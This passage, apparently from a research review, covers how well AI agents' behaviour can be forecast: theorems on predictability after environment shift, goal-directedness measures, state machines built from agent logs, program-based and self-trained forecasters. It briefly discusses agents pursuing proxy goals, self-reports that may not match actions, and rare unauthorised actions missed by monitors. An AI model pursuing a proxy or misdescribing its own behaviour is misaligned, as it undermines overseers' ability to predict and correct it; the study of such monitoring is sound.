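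The proposition assumes much of its conclusion by requiring that adaptation does harm. That requirement is met in matching pennies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not when agents want to coordinate. When drivers settle on one side of the road, for example, each driver's adjustment helps the others. The condition that responses be strong must also specify their direction, since a large response away from the harmful behaviour would help the system. The proposition gives conditions under which exploiting a pattern will backfire, but not how often deployed AI systems meet them.

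Their empirical cases show only that people adapt to the systems they use. They cite research in which people who relied on GPS formed weaker mental maps, and insurance schemes in which monitoring can change how people drive. These cases don't measure whether forecasts of those people's behaviour became less accurate, or whether refitting would have restored the accuracy.

Trivedi and colleagues hold that open societies would still need ways for affected people to contest an AI system's decisions, even if the system could foresee every reaction to its deployment. More broadly, they argue that interacting agents usually have several possible stable arrangements, some much better than others. The agent with three accurate forecasts is a small example. A perfect forecaster could list all three and say what would follow from announcing each, but choosing between them means deciding what the agent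 should do. That is a decision about goals, so a forecaster that leaves goals out can't make it.

The paper recommends testing AI systems against opponents that adapt to them, with a stated limit on how many levels deep each side models the other. Such tests would also measure what the theorems do not determine, including how strongly a particular agent responds to a forecast and whether repeated refitting converges.

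## What theorems say about unfamiliar situations, and what assuming a goal adds

An agent can become hard to predict even if it doesn't react to the forecaster, because its surroundings can change in ways that the record of its behaviour doesn't cover. Forecasters usually handle this by assuming the agent has a goal and working out which actions would serve it in the new surroundings. Bellot and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, calculated how well this can work. They found that the forecaster often can't tell what the agent will do, even when the forecaster knows exactly what the agent is trying to maximise and the agent always picks the action it expects to be best.

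### An agent with a hidden world model

In their set-up, the forecaster sees the circumstances, the agent's action and the resulting *utility*, a number between 0 and 1 that the agent tries to maximise on average. The agent chooses using a *causal world model*, which specifies what influences what and implies what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value. The forecaster can't see this model. Bellot and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices are consistent with such a model, not that one literally exists inside the machine.

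An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for everything the forecaster can measure there after each action. This is a reasonable assumption about an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. A grounded agent can still be wrong about why its actions have their effects.

In the familiar environment, a forecaster with enough data can work out which action a grounded agent expects to be best. After the environment shifts, several world models may fit the earlier data but imply different best actions. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if the forecaster can rule out at least one action because it isn't the best under any model that fits. The agent is *strongly predictable* if only one action remains. When there are only two actions, the two definitions are equivalent.

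The record has to include every action in every kind of circumstance, so the agent must have explored at some point. The theorems also assume unlimited data, so a forecaster with a small sample faces additional uncertainty.

### Two world models that fit one record

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Utility is 1 if the patient gets well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure also matters and is either 0 or 1. Patients are of five equally common kinds, which differ in ways that nobody measures.

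The hospital is now considering using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows who gets well in the original hospital, and who would get well with the second drug according to two world models. Each pair of answers gives the result of treatment 0, then treatment 1.

| Kind of patient | Original blood pressure | Original hospital | Model A, pressure fixed at 1 | Model B, pressure fixed at 1 |
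|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who get well | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both models match every frequency in the original hospital, where treatment 1 is better. With the second drug, an agent with model A chooses treatment 1, and one with model B chooses treatment 0. The models disagree only about patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5, because the drug changes their blood pressure and the record has no such patients at level 1.

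### How far the record narrows the choice

The forecaster can still calculate how much the possible models differ. The *preference gap* in favour of treatment 1 is the average utility the agent expects from treatment 1 minus the average it expects from treatment 0.

The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose pressure was already 1. All of them get well with treatment 1, and half of them, or 20% of all patients, get well with treatment 0. For the other 60%, the forecaster has to allow for any result. The worst case for treatment 1 is that it cures none of them and treatment 0 cures them all:

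Treatment 1 is worth at least 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

Treatment 0 is worth at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

The worst case for treatment 0 is the reverse. Treatment 0 is then worth 0.2 and treatment 1 is worth 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least −0.8. The forecaster can rule out a treatment only if the gap in favour of the other is above zero even in the worst case. Both lower bounds are negative, so the forecaster can't rule out either treatment. With no record, both bounds would be −1, so the record rules out some world models but neither treatment.

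Theorem 1 extends this calculation to agents that see some circumstances c before acting, and to shifts that fix any set of variables at values z. For each action d, let a(d) be the share of cases in which c and z occurred together, u(d) the average utility in those cases, and m(d) the share of cases in which the variables did not have the values z. The forecaster can rule out an action d\* if and only if some other action d satisfies

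u(d)a(d) / [a(d) + m(d)] − [u(d\*)a(d\*) + m(d\*)] / [a(d\*) + m(d\*)] > 0

The first term is the lowest utility the agent could expect from d under any model that fits the record, and the second is the highest it could expect from d\*. The medical AI sees no circumstances before choosing, so each denominator is 1 and the formula again gives 0.4 − 0.8.

In this example, the forecaster can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's advantage among patients already at level 1, counted as a share of all patients, exceeds the share whose pressure the drug changes. This requires more than half of all patients to have been at level 1 already. If 90% were, and treatment 1 cured 80% of them while treatment 0 cured 50%, the advantage would be 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27. This is more than the 0.10 whose pressure the drug changes, so the forecaster could rule out treatment 0.

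The formula depends on what followed each action, not on how often the agent chose it, so two agents with opposite habits in the same hospital would have the same bounds. The forecaster uses the record to infer what the agent could have learned about the world, then predicts its choice by assuming that it maximises a known utility.

### Records from several environments

Theorem 2 covers an agent grounded in several environments, each of which already fixes some of the variables that the shift will fix. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 20% of patients in the original record had both planned values. The bound for either treatment is at best 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In an earlier trial, researchers fixed everyone's diet at the planned value, and 60% of the patients had the planned blood pressure. If treatment 1 cured 90% of those patients and treatment 0 cured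 10%, the bound in favour of treatment 1 becomes 0.54 − 0.06 − 0.40 = 0.08, and the forecaster can rule out treatment 0.

A forecaster may also take the lowest value for one action from one environment and the highest value for the other action from a different one. Bellot and colleagues prove that using several environments never gives a weaker bound than using the original one alone. However, the agent's own world model has to match the trial's results, and data that only the forecaster has seen doesn't show what the agent believes.

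Assumptions about causes can also narrow the range. Suppose the agent believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. It will then assume that the patients who were already at level 1 are typical of everyone at level 1. Among those patients, treatment 1 cured all and treatment 0 cured half, so the agent will choose treatment 1. The forecaster can't confirm from the record that the agent believes this, and models A and B both include such a hidden factor.

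*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a more optimistic result about recovering an agent's beliefs. It shows how to infer an agent's world model from its policy and a known goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal. It considers agents that accept goals as instructions and perform well enough on many simple ones, such as bringing the environment into a chosen state. Its algorithms recovered accurate world models even from agents that fell far short of the competence the theorem assumes. The result doesn't contradict the medical example, because the paper's environments are fully observed, while the medical example depends on hidden kinds of patient.

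### When the agent knows only that something has changed

So far the agent has known exactly what the shift does. Theorem 3 covers an agent that knows which variables the shift affects but not how. In that case the forecaster cannot rule out any action, however long the record.

The proof sorts patients by how they respond to blood pressure under a given treatment. Some would get well at neither level, some only at level 0, some only at level 1, and some at both. Any record fits a model in which no patients would get well at both levels. In that model, the shift might give everyone who needs one level the other level, so that nobody gets well. Any record also fits a model in which every patient would get well at one level or both, and there the shift might give everyone a level that works. The agent could therefore believe that nobody would get well under one treatment and everybody would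 under the other. The preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1, the same range as with no record.

A vague warning can thus undo everything a forecaster has learned about an agent that acts on its own interpretation of the warning. But the theorem requires the forecaster to allow for every interpretation, including far-fetched ones. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover all possible behaviours with certainty, without assigning them probabilities. A forecaster who considers some world models more likely than others can still give useful odds, but those odds depend on the forecaster's prior as well as the record.

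Theorem 4 assumes that the agent also learns how common each set of circumstances is in the new environment, though it still doesn't know how the shift works. This extra information can be enough to rule out an action, but not in the paper's example. There, the medical AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have blood pressure 1, compared with 40% in the original hospital. For those patients, the bound in favour of treatment 1 is roughly −0.55 and the bound in favour of treatment 0 is −1, so both treatments remain possible. Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 4 gives only a sufficient condition, so an agent that doesn't meet it may still be predictable. The formula in the paper's main text has the sign of one term reversed, but the version in the appendix reproduces the bounds above.

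### When the agent pursues a proxy

The remaining assumptions are that the agent is perfectly grounded, maximises exactly, and cares about the same utility that the forecaster measures. Bellot and colleagues relax each of them. If the agent's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, a random search over possible beliefs lowers the medical bounds from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent notices only differences in utility larger than some threshold, the forecaster can rule out an action only if the bound exceeds that threshold, rather than zero.

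The third assumption matters most. An agent may have learned to pursue a *proxy*, something that correlated with the measured utility in training but differs from it. If the forecaster knows nothing about how the two relate, the record again places no limit on the preference gap. In the paper's example, the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured marker in at least 90% of the cases where the marker indicates health. The bounds become 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

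Bounds of this form can never rule out an action, since a probability minus 1 is never above zero. The assumption applies only to patients whom the marker shows as healthy, so the AI might consider all the others healthy too. If the forecaster can also assume that the AI agrees with the marker at least 90% of the time when it indicates illness, a strong record can still be enough to rule out an action. In the case where 90% of patients were already at level 1, the bound in favour of treatment 1 falls from 0.17 to about 0.05, which still rules out treatment 0.

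### What is left to a forecaster who assumes no goal

These limits apply even when the forecaster favours the goal-based method by assuming that the agent's utility is known and that the agent acts optimally. A forecaster who makes neither assumption can't get tighter guarantees about an agent that knows of the shift and recalculates, because more agents are consistent with the same observed behaviour.

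Some agents do not recalculate when the situation changes. Suppose the medical AI follows a fixed policy whose only input is the patient's blood pressure, and nobody tells it about the second drug. Like the thermostat wired to an air conditioner, it will respond to a level of 1 caused by the drug exactly as it responded to a natural one. A forecaster can then predict its choices from the record, even if those choices have become harmful.

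Predicting from the record of behaviour alone works only for inputs that the record covers. Any action on another input is consistent with the record, so a forecaster has to assume some regularity, for example that a short program generated the behaviour. Bellot and colleagues mention that a forecaster could also ask a language model what it would do in an unfamiliar situation, but caution that its answer may not match its actions. They also note that developers might train an agent never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their utility. A forecast that assumes the agent maximises utility would then miss this rule, even though it might be obvious from the agent's past refusals.

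A forecaster can mix a goal-based and a behaviour-based forecast instead of choosing one in advance. By the same argument as for any Bayesian mixture, an equal mixture loses at most 1 bit more in total than the better of the two. After a shift to a new environment, however, the weights from the old one can be a problem. If the behaviour-based forecast was 10 bits better on the old record, it starts with about 1,000 times the weight of the goal-based forecast, which at first has almost no effect on the mixture. Resetting the weights to equal when the environment changes restores the 1-bit limit for the new actions. Even then, the mixture predicts the first action after the shift well only if one of the two forecasts does.

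### Testing whether a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. The paper's measure of how goal-directed a system is, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on how much attributing goals to the system improves predictions of its behaviour.

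To calculate it, a researcher chooses a utility function U and considers every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each one, the researcher finds the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of model agents that pursue U with different degrees of success. The researcher then selects the model agent q that best predicts the observed agent's policy π, and compares it with a uniform guess:

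MEG = the largest value, over all such q, of the expected sum of [log q(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

The expectation is over what π does, and the sum is over all its decisions.

For example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or right, and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model agent that fits best also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its log loss is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for the uniform guess, so MEG is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats (the paper's natural-logarithm units). A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero.

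A mouse that always runs away also scores 1 bit, because avoiding the cheese counts as equally good evidence that the cheese matters. Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, and an agent scores zero for any utility it can't affect. If the researcher doesn't know the utility, an algorithm can search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. For an optimal agent, the true reward scored 37.8 nats. When the agent made a random move 10% of the time, the true reward scored only 2.4, although a utility found by search still scored 26.1. A likely reason is that the model agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent made all mistakes equally often. A researcher who has the right goal can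 therefore still get a low score by having the wrong model of the agent's errors.

In a second experiment, they enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell to 18.9, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. The search still found utilities that scored between 32 and 36, because the optimal agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour fit the goal of reaching only that part. With a target of one square, the search scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, so it can miss the best explanation.

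### Limits of the measure

MEG compares a goal's predictions with a uniform guess, not with a forecast based on past behaviour. A forecaster who had only counted that the mouse goes towards the smell 80% of the time would also have a log loss of 0.72 bits. In a familiar environment, a complete record predicts behaviour at least as well as any goal. A positive score shows that the goal predicts better than chance, but to show that the goal is worth adding to a record, a forecaster would have to compare the two when the record is short or the environment is new.

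MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score applies only to the situations measured and can change when the environment changes. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the environment, which a forecaster with only a trace can't do, and which may take too much computation in complex environments. The score also depends on what the researcher thinks the goal might be about. Any agent that never randomises gets the maximum score if the possible goals include taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model would reveal little if the possible goals concerned only its own text.

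Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness, including maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse has no cheese to find, so every path is equally good and wandering at random can't be told apart from looking for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns. In both cases every policy achieves the same utility, so MEG is zero. That score doesn't show what the mouse wants, but it is useful to a forecaster because knowing the goal wouldn't help predict the mouse's next move.

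Their point about how finely to describe a goal matters more for prediction. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. All three goals can fit the same record of behaviour equally well and still lead to different forecasts when the cheese is replaced with other food. The forecaster can't tell from a high score in the old environment which goal to use in the new one.

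Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If each mouse's move depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, but the measure assumes no loops. Some models allow for mutual influence, but their calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Bellot and colleagues likewise warn that their bounds may be unreliable under feedback. An agent that reacts to being forecast creates this kind of loop, so both results apply to environment shift but not, as they stand, to adaptation to the forecaster.

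### Comparing the two kinds of forecast after a shift

Some later work checks whether language models behave as goal-based forecasts assume. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model performs a task with how well it could perform if it fully used its abilities. Researchers test those abilities separately, such as how accurately the model can measure the blocks it needs to build a tower. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than random. A model that measures badly can therefore score 1 while building a mediocre tower. If a model scores well below 1, a forecast based on its abilities and assigned goal will overestimate what it achieves.

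*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to changed environments. The researchers first check what an agent can do, then change its environment in controlled ways and give it tasks with several goals, to see whether its behaviour still fits the goal. They also examine the agent's internal representations, which could help distinguish between goals that are consistent with the same actions.

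Jha and colleagues compared the two approaches directly and found that inferred programs carried over to new environments better than inferred goals did, but their agents followed scripts. One script was to patrol counterclockwise, which is easy to write as a program but hard to describe as a place the agent wants to reach. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about agents that find a new route when the old one no longer serves their goal.

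## Experiments on AI agents that do not react to being forecast

How close a forecaster can get to the theoretical limits depends on how regular the observed agent's behaviour is. Researchers have measured this for coding agents, web-browsing agents, customer-service agents and simulated household robots, using forecasters ranging from a table of counts to a retrained copy of the observed model. In all of these experiments the observed agent received no information about the forecasts, which makes them the easiest test of behaviour-based prediction.

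### Building a state machine from logs

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turned logs of language-model agents from twelve public datasets into state machines. A *state machine* is a set of states joined by arrows, each standing for an action that moves the machine from one state to another. Cho and colleagues first replaced each message with a short label, so a log might read "user, search, edit, search, execute". Each dataset has between 6 and 42 labels. The labels leave out content, so editing the right file and editing the wrong file are both recorded as "edit".

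The construction begins with a *prefix tree*, which has a separate state for every distinct beginning of a trace. The example trace gives six states: an empty start, "user", "user, search", and so on up to the complete trace. The two searches lead to different states because different actions came before them. A prefix tree can follow every trace in the log, but it cannot follow a new trace past the point where it differs from all of them.

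The next step merges all states reached by the same action. The two search states become one, and the path from search to edit and back becomes a loop. This reduces the six states to five, one for the start and one for each label. In general, the machine has one more state than there are labels, so the twelve machines have between 7 and 43 states. The merged machine can follow traces that never occurred, such as one that goes round the loop three times before executing.

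Finally, the method removes one-off digressions by deleting any arrow used only once in the whole log, unless it is the only arrow leaving its state.

To forecast an action, the method counts what followed the current state in the training traces and adds one to every count:

P(action) = (times the action followed this state + 1) / (times any action followed it + number of possible actions)

Suppose there are 4 possible actions, and after "search" the agent chose edit 3 times and execute once. Edit then gets a probability of (3 + 1) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, execute gets 0.25, and the other two actions get 0.125 each. Without the 1 added to each count, edit would get 0.75 and the two unseen actions would get zero, so the log loss would be infinite the first time either occurred. The last step of the construction would delete the arrow from search to execute if the log contained no other example of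 it, but the formula still counts that example.

Because the state records only the last label, the forecaster is in effect a table of which action follows which. Cho and colleagues confirmed this on all twelve datasets, where the forecaster's cross-entropy was within 0.0009 bits of such a table's.

### How predictable the next label is

A forecaster that used only the overall frequency of each label had a cross-entropy of 2.44 bits per action, averaged over five datasets. The state machine reduced this to 0.93 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely actions instead of five. The best method tried, which also used the last seven labels, reached 0.73 bits. Most of the reduction therefore came from the last label alone.

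A more detailed machine can do much worse. RPNI, an older algorithm for learning state machines, needs examples of sequences the agent would never produce in order to decide which states to merge. Without such examples, it merged too few states and ended up with hundreds or tens of thousands of them. Few traces passed through each state, so the estimated probabilities were unreliable, and RPNI averaged 3.40 bits, worse than the plain frequencies.

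Cho and colleagues also gave the machine's probabilities and its 15 most common continuations to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it to predict the next label. They compared this with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that extracts typical sequences of steps from successful runs. The table shows the percentage of labels predicted correctly. The last two columns show each method's results without a language model, on larger samples.

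| Dataset | Language model with workflow memory | Language model with state machine | Workflow memory alone | State machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 65.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 67.7 | 70.5 | 26.6 | 65.7 |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 56.5 | 57.3 | 55.9 | 69.2 |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 52.9 | 65.1 | 63.5 | 72.6 |
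| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 28.5 | 45.6 | 19.8 | 61.8 |

The machine's lead of almost 16 points on WebArena disappears when no language model is used. The two methods evidently captured similar information about those agents, but the language model made better use of the machine's short list of probabilities. The format also mattered on the retail data. Accuracy was 52.2% when the prompt described the complete machine, slightly below the rival's 52.9%, and rose to 65.1% only with the short list. Cho and colleagues chose that format using the retail data, so the retail result isn't an independent test. In all three customer-service datasets, predictions made directly from the machine's counts were better than those of the language model given the counts, although the samples differed.

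The state machine's largest lead with a language model, 100.0% against 74.7% on the coding dataset SWE-smith, doesn't fit the paper's other results. If the most frequent next label were always right, the counts would give it a probability close to 1 and the machine's cross-entropy would be close to zero, but it is 0.64 bits per action.

### Forecasting the agent or its surroundings

Some labels in these traces are not actions by the agent. After a customer-service agent looks up an order, the next label is the database's reply, which the machine predicts with 100% confidence. Such predictions raise the accuracy without testing whether the machine can predict the agent's actions.

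In the SWE-agent logs, always predicting the most common label would be right 49.1% of the time. That label covers messages to the agent, mostly the output of its commands. The state machine is right 65.7% of the time, so if it predicts all of these messages correctly, it predicts the agent's own actions correctly only about a third of the time. This is because the last label before the agent acts is usually a message, and the machine's state then no longer records what the agent did before that message. The forecast is therefore much the same whether the agent has just searched or just edited.

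Longer histories improved the forecasts. Using the last seven labels lowered the cross-entropy on SWE-agent from 1.07 bits to 0.69, and combining forecasts from several lengths of history, much as a mixture forecaster would, gave 0.70. A small neural network that read up to 50 earlier labels had a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits and predicted 85.0% of labels correctly, which by the same calculation is about 70% of the agent's own actions. Its cross-entropy on SWE-agent was 0.18 bits lower than that of Cho and colleagues' best method, although they describe the network as within 0.05 bits of that method on every shared dataset. The comparison is approximate because the data were split into training and test traces differently for the two methods.

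The paper's conclusion that behaviour depends mostly on the preceding action is therefore too strong for coding agents. A table of pairs of consecutive actions captures the alternation between commands and replies, but the choice of command depends on more of the history.

### Does the deployment software matter more than the model?

When a developer replaces an agent's model but keeps the surrounding software, a forecaster with a good record of the old model's behaviour wants to know whether that record still applies. Cho and colleagues argue that the software, with its tools, tasks and prompts, shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does. Their evidence comes from tau2-bench, where four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) worked on the same customer-service tasks with the same tools. A single machine could follow each model's traces in full.

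That result is weak evidence, because Cho and colleagues built the machine from the traces of all four models. Merging states never removes a path, so the machine contains almost every transition that any of the four made in training. The machine would have passed the test even if the models had behaved quite differently.

A better test is to build the machine from one model's traces and try it on the other models' traces. On average, these machines could follow 96.2% of the steps in the airline tasks, 97.2% in retail and 99.0% in telecom, so the four models mostly used the same transitions.

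But a machine can follow a trace and still predict it badly. Suppose that after each search, one model edits 9 times in 10 and otherwise executes, while another executes 9 times in 10 and otherwise edits. A machine built from either model can follow every trace of the other. Yet a forecaster that used the first model's frequencies to predict the second would have an average log loss of 3.0 bits per choice, compared with 0.47 bits for one that used the second model's own frequencies. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in how often they make each transition, and a forecast consists of those frequencies.

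Another of their results suggests how much accuracy is lost in practice when a forecaster is applied to a different model. They predicted whether an agent would fail at its task from features of its trace, such as how surprising its steps were under the machine. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen failed run received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average score was 0.877 when the training and test traces came from the same model and 0.786 when they came from different models.

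The experiment also varied only the model. To compare the model's influence with the software's, researchers would also have to run the same model in different software on the same tasks. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the tools and tasks largely determine which actions can follow which. After a change of model, a forecaster could keep the structure of the machine but would need to measure the frequencies again.

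### Rare actions

Cho and colleagues calculate how many traces it takes to see every transition at least once. If a transition appears in a run with probability at least p, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is no more than exp(−pN). With r transitions, the chance of missing any of them is at most r times that. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ gives

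N = ln(r / δ) / p

With p = 0.01 and a 5% risk, N is about 693 runs for the 51 transitions in the SWE-agent machine. In practice, the machine could follow 99% of the steps in new traces after 240 runs.

The bound gives little assurance about actions rarer than p. A transition that occurs in one run in a thousand has an even chance of not appearing in 693 runs, and keeping that chance to the same 5% would take about 6,900 runs. If a rare transition appears only once, the last step of the construction normally deletes its arrow. A single unauthorised payment in the log could therefore be missing from the machine's diagram, although the smoothed counts would still include it.

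### Programs instead of tables

A table of pairs can't represent an agent that walks left until it meets a wall and then turns back, because the wall isn't in the table. The forecaster ROTE uses a language model to write short programs, then weights them by how well they match the observed steps. It handles such an agent easily because its programs read the current situation and can keep a memory.

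In their experiments, Jha and colleagues had the language model write 30 programs for each forecast. Each program's starting weight was the probability that the language model gave to its text. ROTE discarded programs that matched none of the 20 observed steps and had the language model replace them. One program written for a household robot is a simple checklist: explore if that tool is available, otherwise pick something up, otherwise put something down, and otherwise wait.

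The first observed agents were ten scripted ones that patrolled a small grid with walls and coloured blocks or carried blocks to chosen places. Ten people then controlled an agent in the same kind of grid and acted out their own interpretations of the scripts. In Partnr, a simulator of homes and offices, language models controlled a robot that did chores, and the forecaster had to predict which tool the robot would use next.

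Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with AutoToM, a goal-based method. In AutoToM, a language model proposes what the agent might want and believe, and inverse planning turns these proposals into a forecast. They also asked a language model to name the next action directly. The table shows each method's best accuracy across three small language models. The forecasts extend about ten steps ahead for the grid agents and one step for the household agents.

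| Observed agents | Random guess | Language model asked directly | Goal-inferring method | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid | 16.7% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 52.2% |
| People in the grid | 16.7% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% |
| Language-model agents in Partnr | 5.3% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 53.7% |

ROTE was clearly the best of these methods for all three kinds of agent, and it also beat behaviour cloning. But it correctly predicted only a third of people's moves, and the result for household agents covers only one forecast per run, made just before the end. That forecast named the tool but not the object the robot would use it on, so "pick up" counted as correct whatever the robot picked up.

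The comparison provides very little evidence about whether inferring goals improves forecasts. In its best configuration, the goal-inferring method was only slightly better than random guessing on scripted agents, and no better than random guessing on people or household agents. With the other two language models, its accuracy was 0.0% on every kind of agent. Random guesses would sometimes have been right, so the method probably produced no usable forecasts with those models. A fair test would need a goal-based method that works on agents known to have goals.

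The same weakness affects ROTE's transfer test, in which its programs kept their lead over the other methods after a scripted agent moved to a new environment. The test shows that a program can transfer when the agent keeps following the same script, but not that programs transfer better than inferred goals, because the goal-inferring method was already close to chance in the original environment.

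Jha and colleagues also checked whether ROTE's accuracy came merely from repetition in the agents' behaviour. Accuracy correlated at 0.064 with how often agents repeated an action and at 0.303 with how often they returned to an earlier situation. Jha and colleagues call both correlations extremely low, but the second suggests that repetitive agents were somewhat easier to predict.

### Where people predicted better

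Jha and colleagues asked other volunteers to watch 20 steps of a run and predict the next five. On average, the volunteers' accuracy did not differ significantly from ROTE's on either scripted agents or human players, but this doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate. The volunteers also had more evidence, because they saw three extra runs of the same agent beforehand that ROTE wasn't given.

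Whether ROTE or people predicted better depended on the task, which the averages don't show. ROTE did better when human players followed a mechanical routine, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, or walking in an L shape. People did better when the player was moving all the pink blocks to a corner or patrolling the grid clockwise, so their advantage wasn't limited to tasks with an obvious goal. Jha and colleagues suggest that stronger language models might close the gap.

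Accuracy also depended on how strictly the programs had to follow a fixed form. For scripted agents, strict state machines worked about as well as freer code. For human players, the best version described state machines in the prompt but let the language model write the code freely. In Partnr, where the agents pursued goals and saw only part of their surroundings, strict state machines did significantly worse than free code. The paper suggests that inverse planning may suit such agents better, although the goal-inferring method tested in Partnr did badly.

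ROTE can also start with a written summary of what the agent has done. The summaries printed in the paper begin with the agent's overall goal or strategy, so this version is closer to attributing a goal to the agent. Its forecasts are still behaviour-based, because ROTE uses no payoff to compute its probabilities. With one language model, the summary raised accuracy on scripted agents from 47.9% to 52.2% but lowered it in Partnr from 53.7% to 16.0%. Jha and colleagues attribute the drop to lost detail, since a summary such as "rearranging objects" omits which objects are where.

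When a forecaster needs to predict many steps, programs are also much faster than the methods that ask a language model again at every step. Writing and checking the programs makes the first prediction slow, but each later one only requires running the code.

### Training a copy of the model to forecast itself

Even a perfect forecaster can't predict an action with confidence if the agent would choose differently on another run. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a forecasting model to estimate this variability in language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering a question. The forecaster reads one finished run and predicts how likely the language model is to give the same answer again. A separate version predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the question.

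Levy and colleagues produced the training data by asking the model each question ten times and comparing the answers. If seven of the ten runs give answer X, a forecaster that reads one of those seven should predict X with probability 6/9, or 0.67, because six of the other nine runs also give X. To measure the effect of a part of the question, they removed that part and ran the model ten more times. A question with six removable parts therefore takes 70 runs.

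The forecaster is a copy of the observed model with an extra output layer, and training adjusts the whole copy. This method requires the observed model's weights and the ability to rerun the model, so a log alone is not enough. Once trained, the forecaster needs only a single pass over a finished run.

Levy and colleagues scored forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the runs in the right order and 0 if the order is unrelated to the truth. They compared their forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, the trained forecaster scored 0.740 on whether the answer would recur, against 0.224 for GPT-5.4 and 0.267 for Claude. In forecasting which parts of the question mattered, the trained forecaster scored 0.653, against 0.417 for GPT-5.4 and 0.522 for Claude.

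The forecaster was trained on the model's behaviour and the readers were not, so these comparisons show that experience of a particular model is valuable, but a large model that had seen labelled examples might have narrowed the gap. Rank correlation also doesn't test calibration. A forecaster that always reported half the correct probability would still get a perfect rank correlation, although its log loss would be much worse.

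The team then tested the effect of leaving out the chain of reasoning or the observed model's weights, this time for their main observed model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Without the reasoning, the score for predicting a repeated answer fell from 0.568 to 0.316. The score for predicting which parts of the question mattered barely changed, falling from 0.723 to 0.714, although the team claimed that performance on both tasks dropped substantially. When the forecaster started from random weights instead of the observed model's, it scored 0.477 on the first task and 0.534 on the second. Starting from the observed model's weights therefore improves the forecasts, but a forecaster can still learn something without them.

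The forecasts also degraded when the kind of question changed. The researchers trained forecasters on two of three datasets (factual claims, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems) and tested them on the third. The scores for predicting a repeated answer were only 0.242 on factual claims, 0.005 on logic puzzles and 0.118 on word problems. After up to about 600 further training steps on the new questions, they rose to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193. Predictions of which parts of the question mattered transferred better, scoring between 0.368 and 0.650 before any further training. This is ordinary environment shift, because the observed model stayed the same but the forecaster had no record of how it behaves on the new questions.

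In a final test, Levy and colleagues put a hint about the answer into the question and predicted whether the model would have answered differently without it. A forecaster that was first trained to judge which parts of a question matter, and then given some further training, scored 0.800. One trained only on hints scored 0.732, less than the 0.768 that Claude scored with no training on the observed model. A trained forecaster's advantage therefore depends on having enough relevant training data.

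### Placing agents on a map

A forecaster may have no record of a new agent but long records of others. It could then use the record of an agent that behaves similarly, if it could find one. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, look for similar agents without running the new one. They give it situations from traces that other agents have already produced and calculate the probability it assigns to each recorded action.

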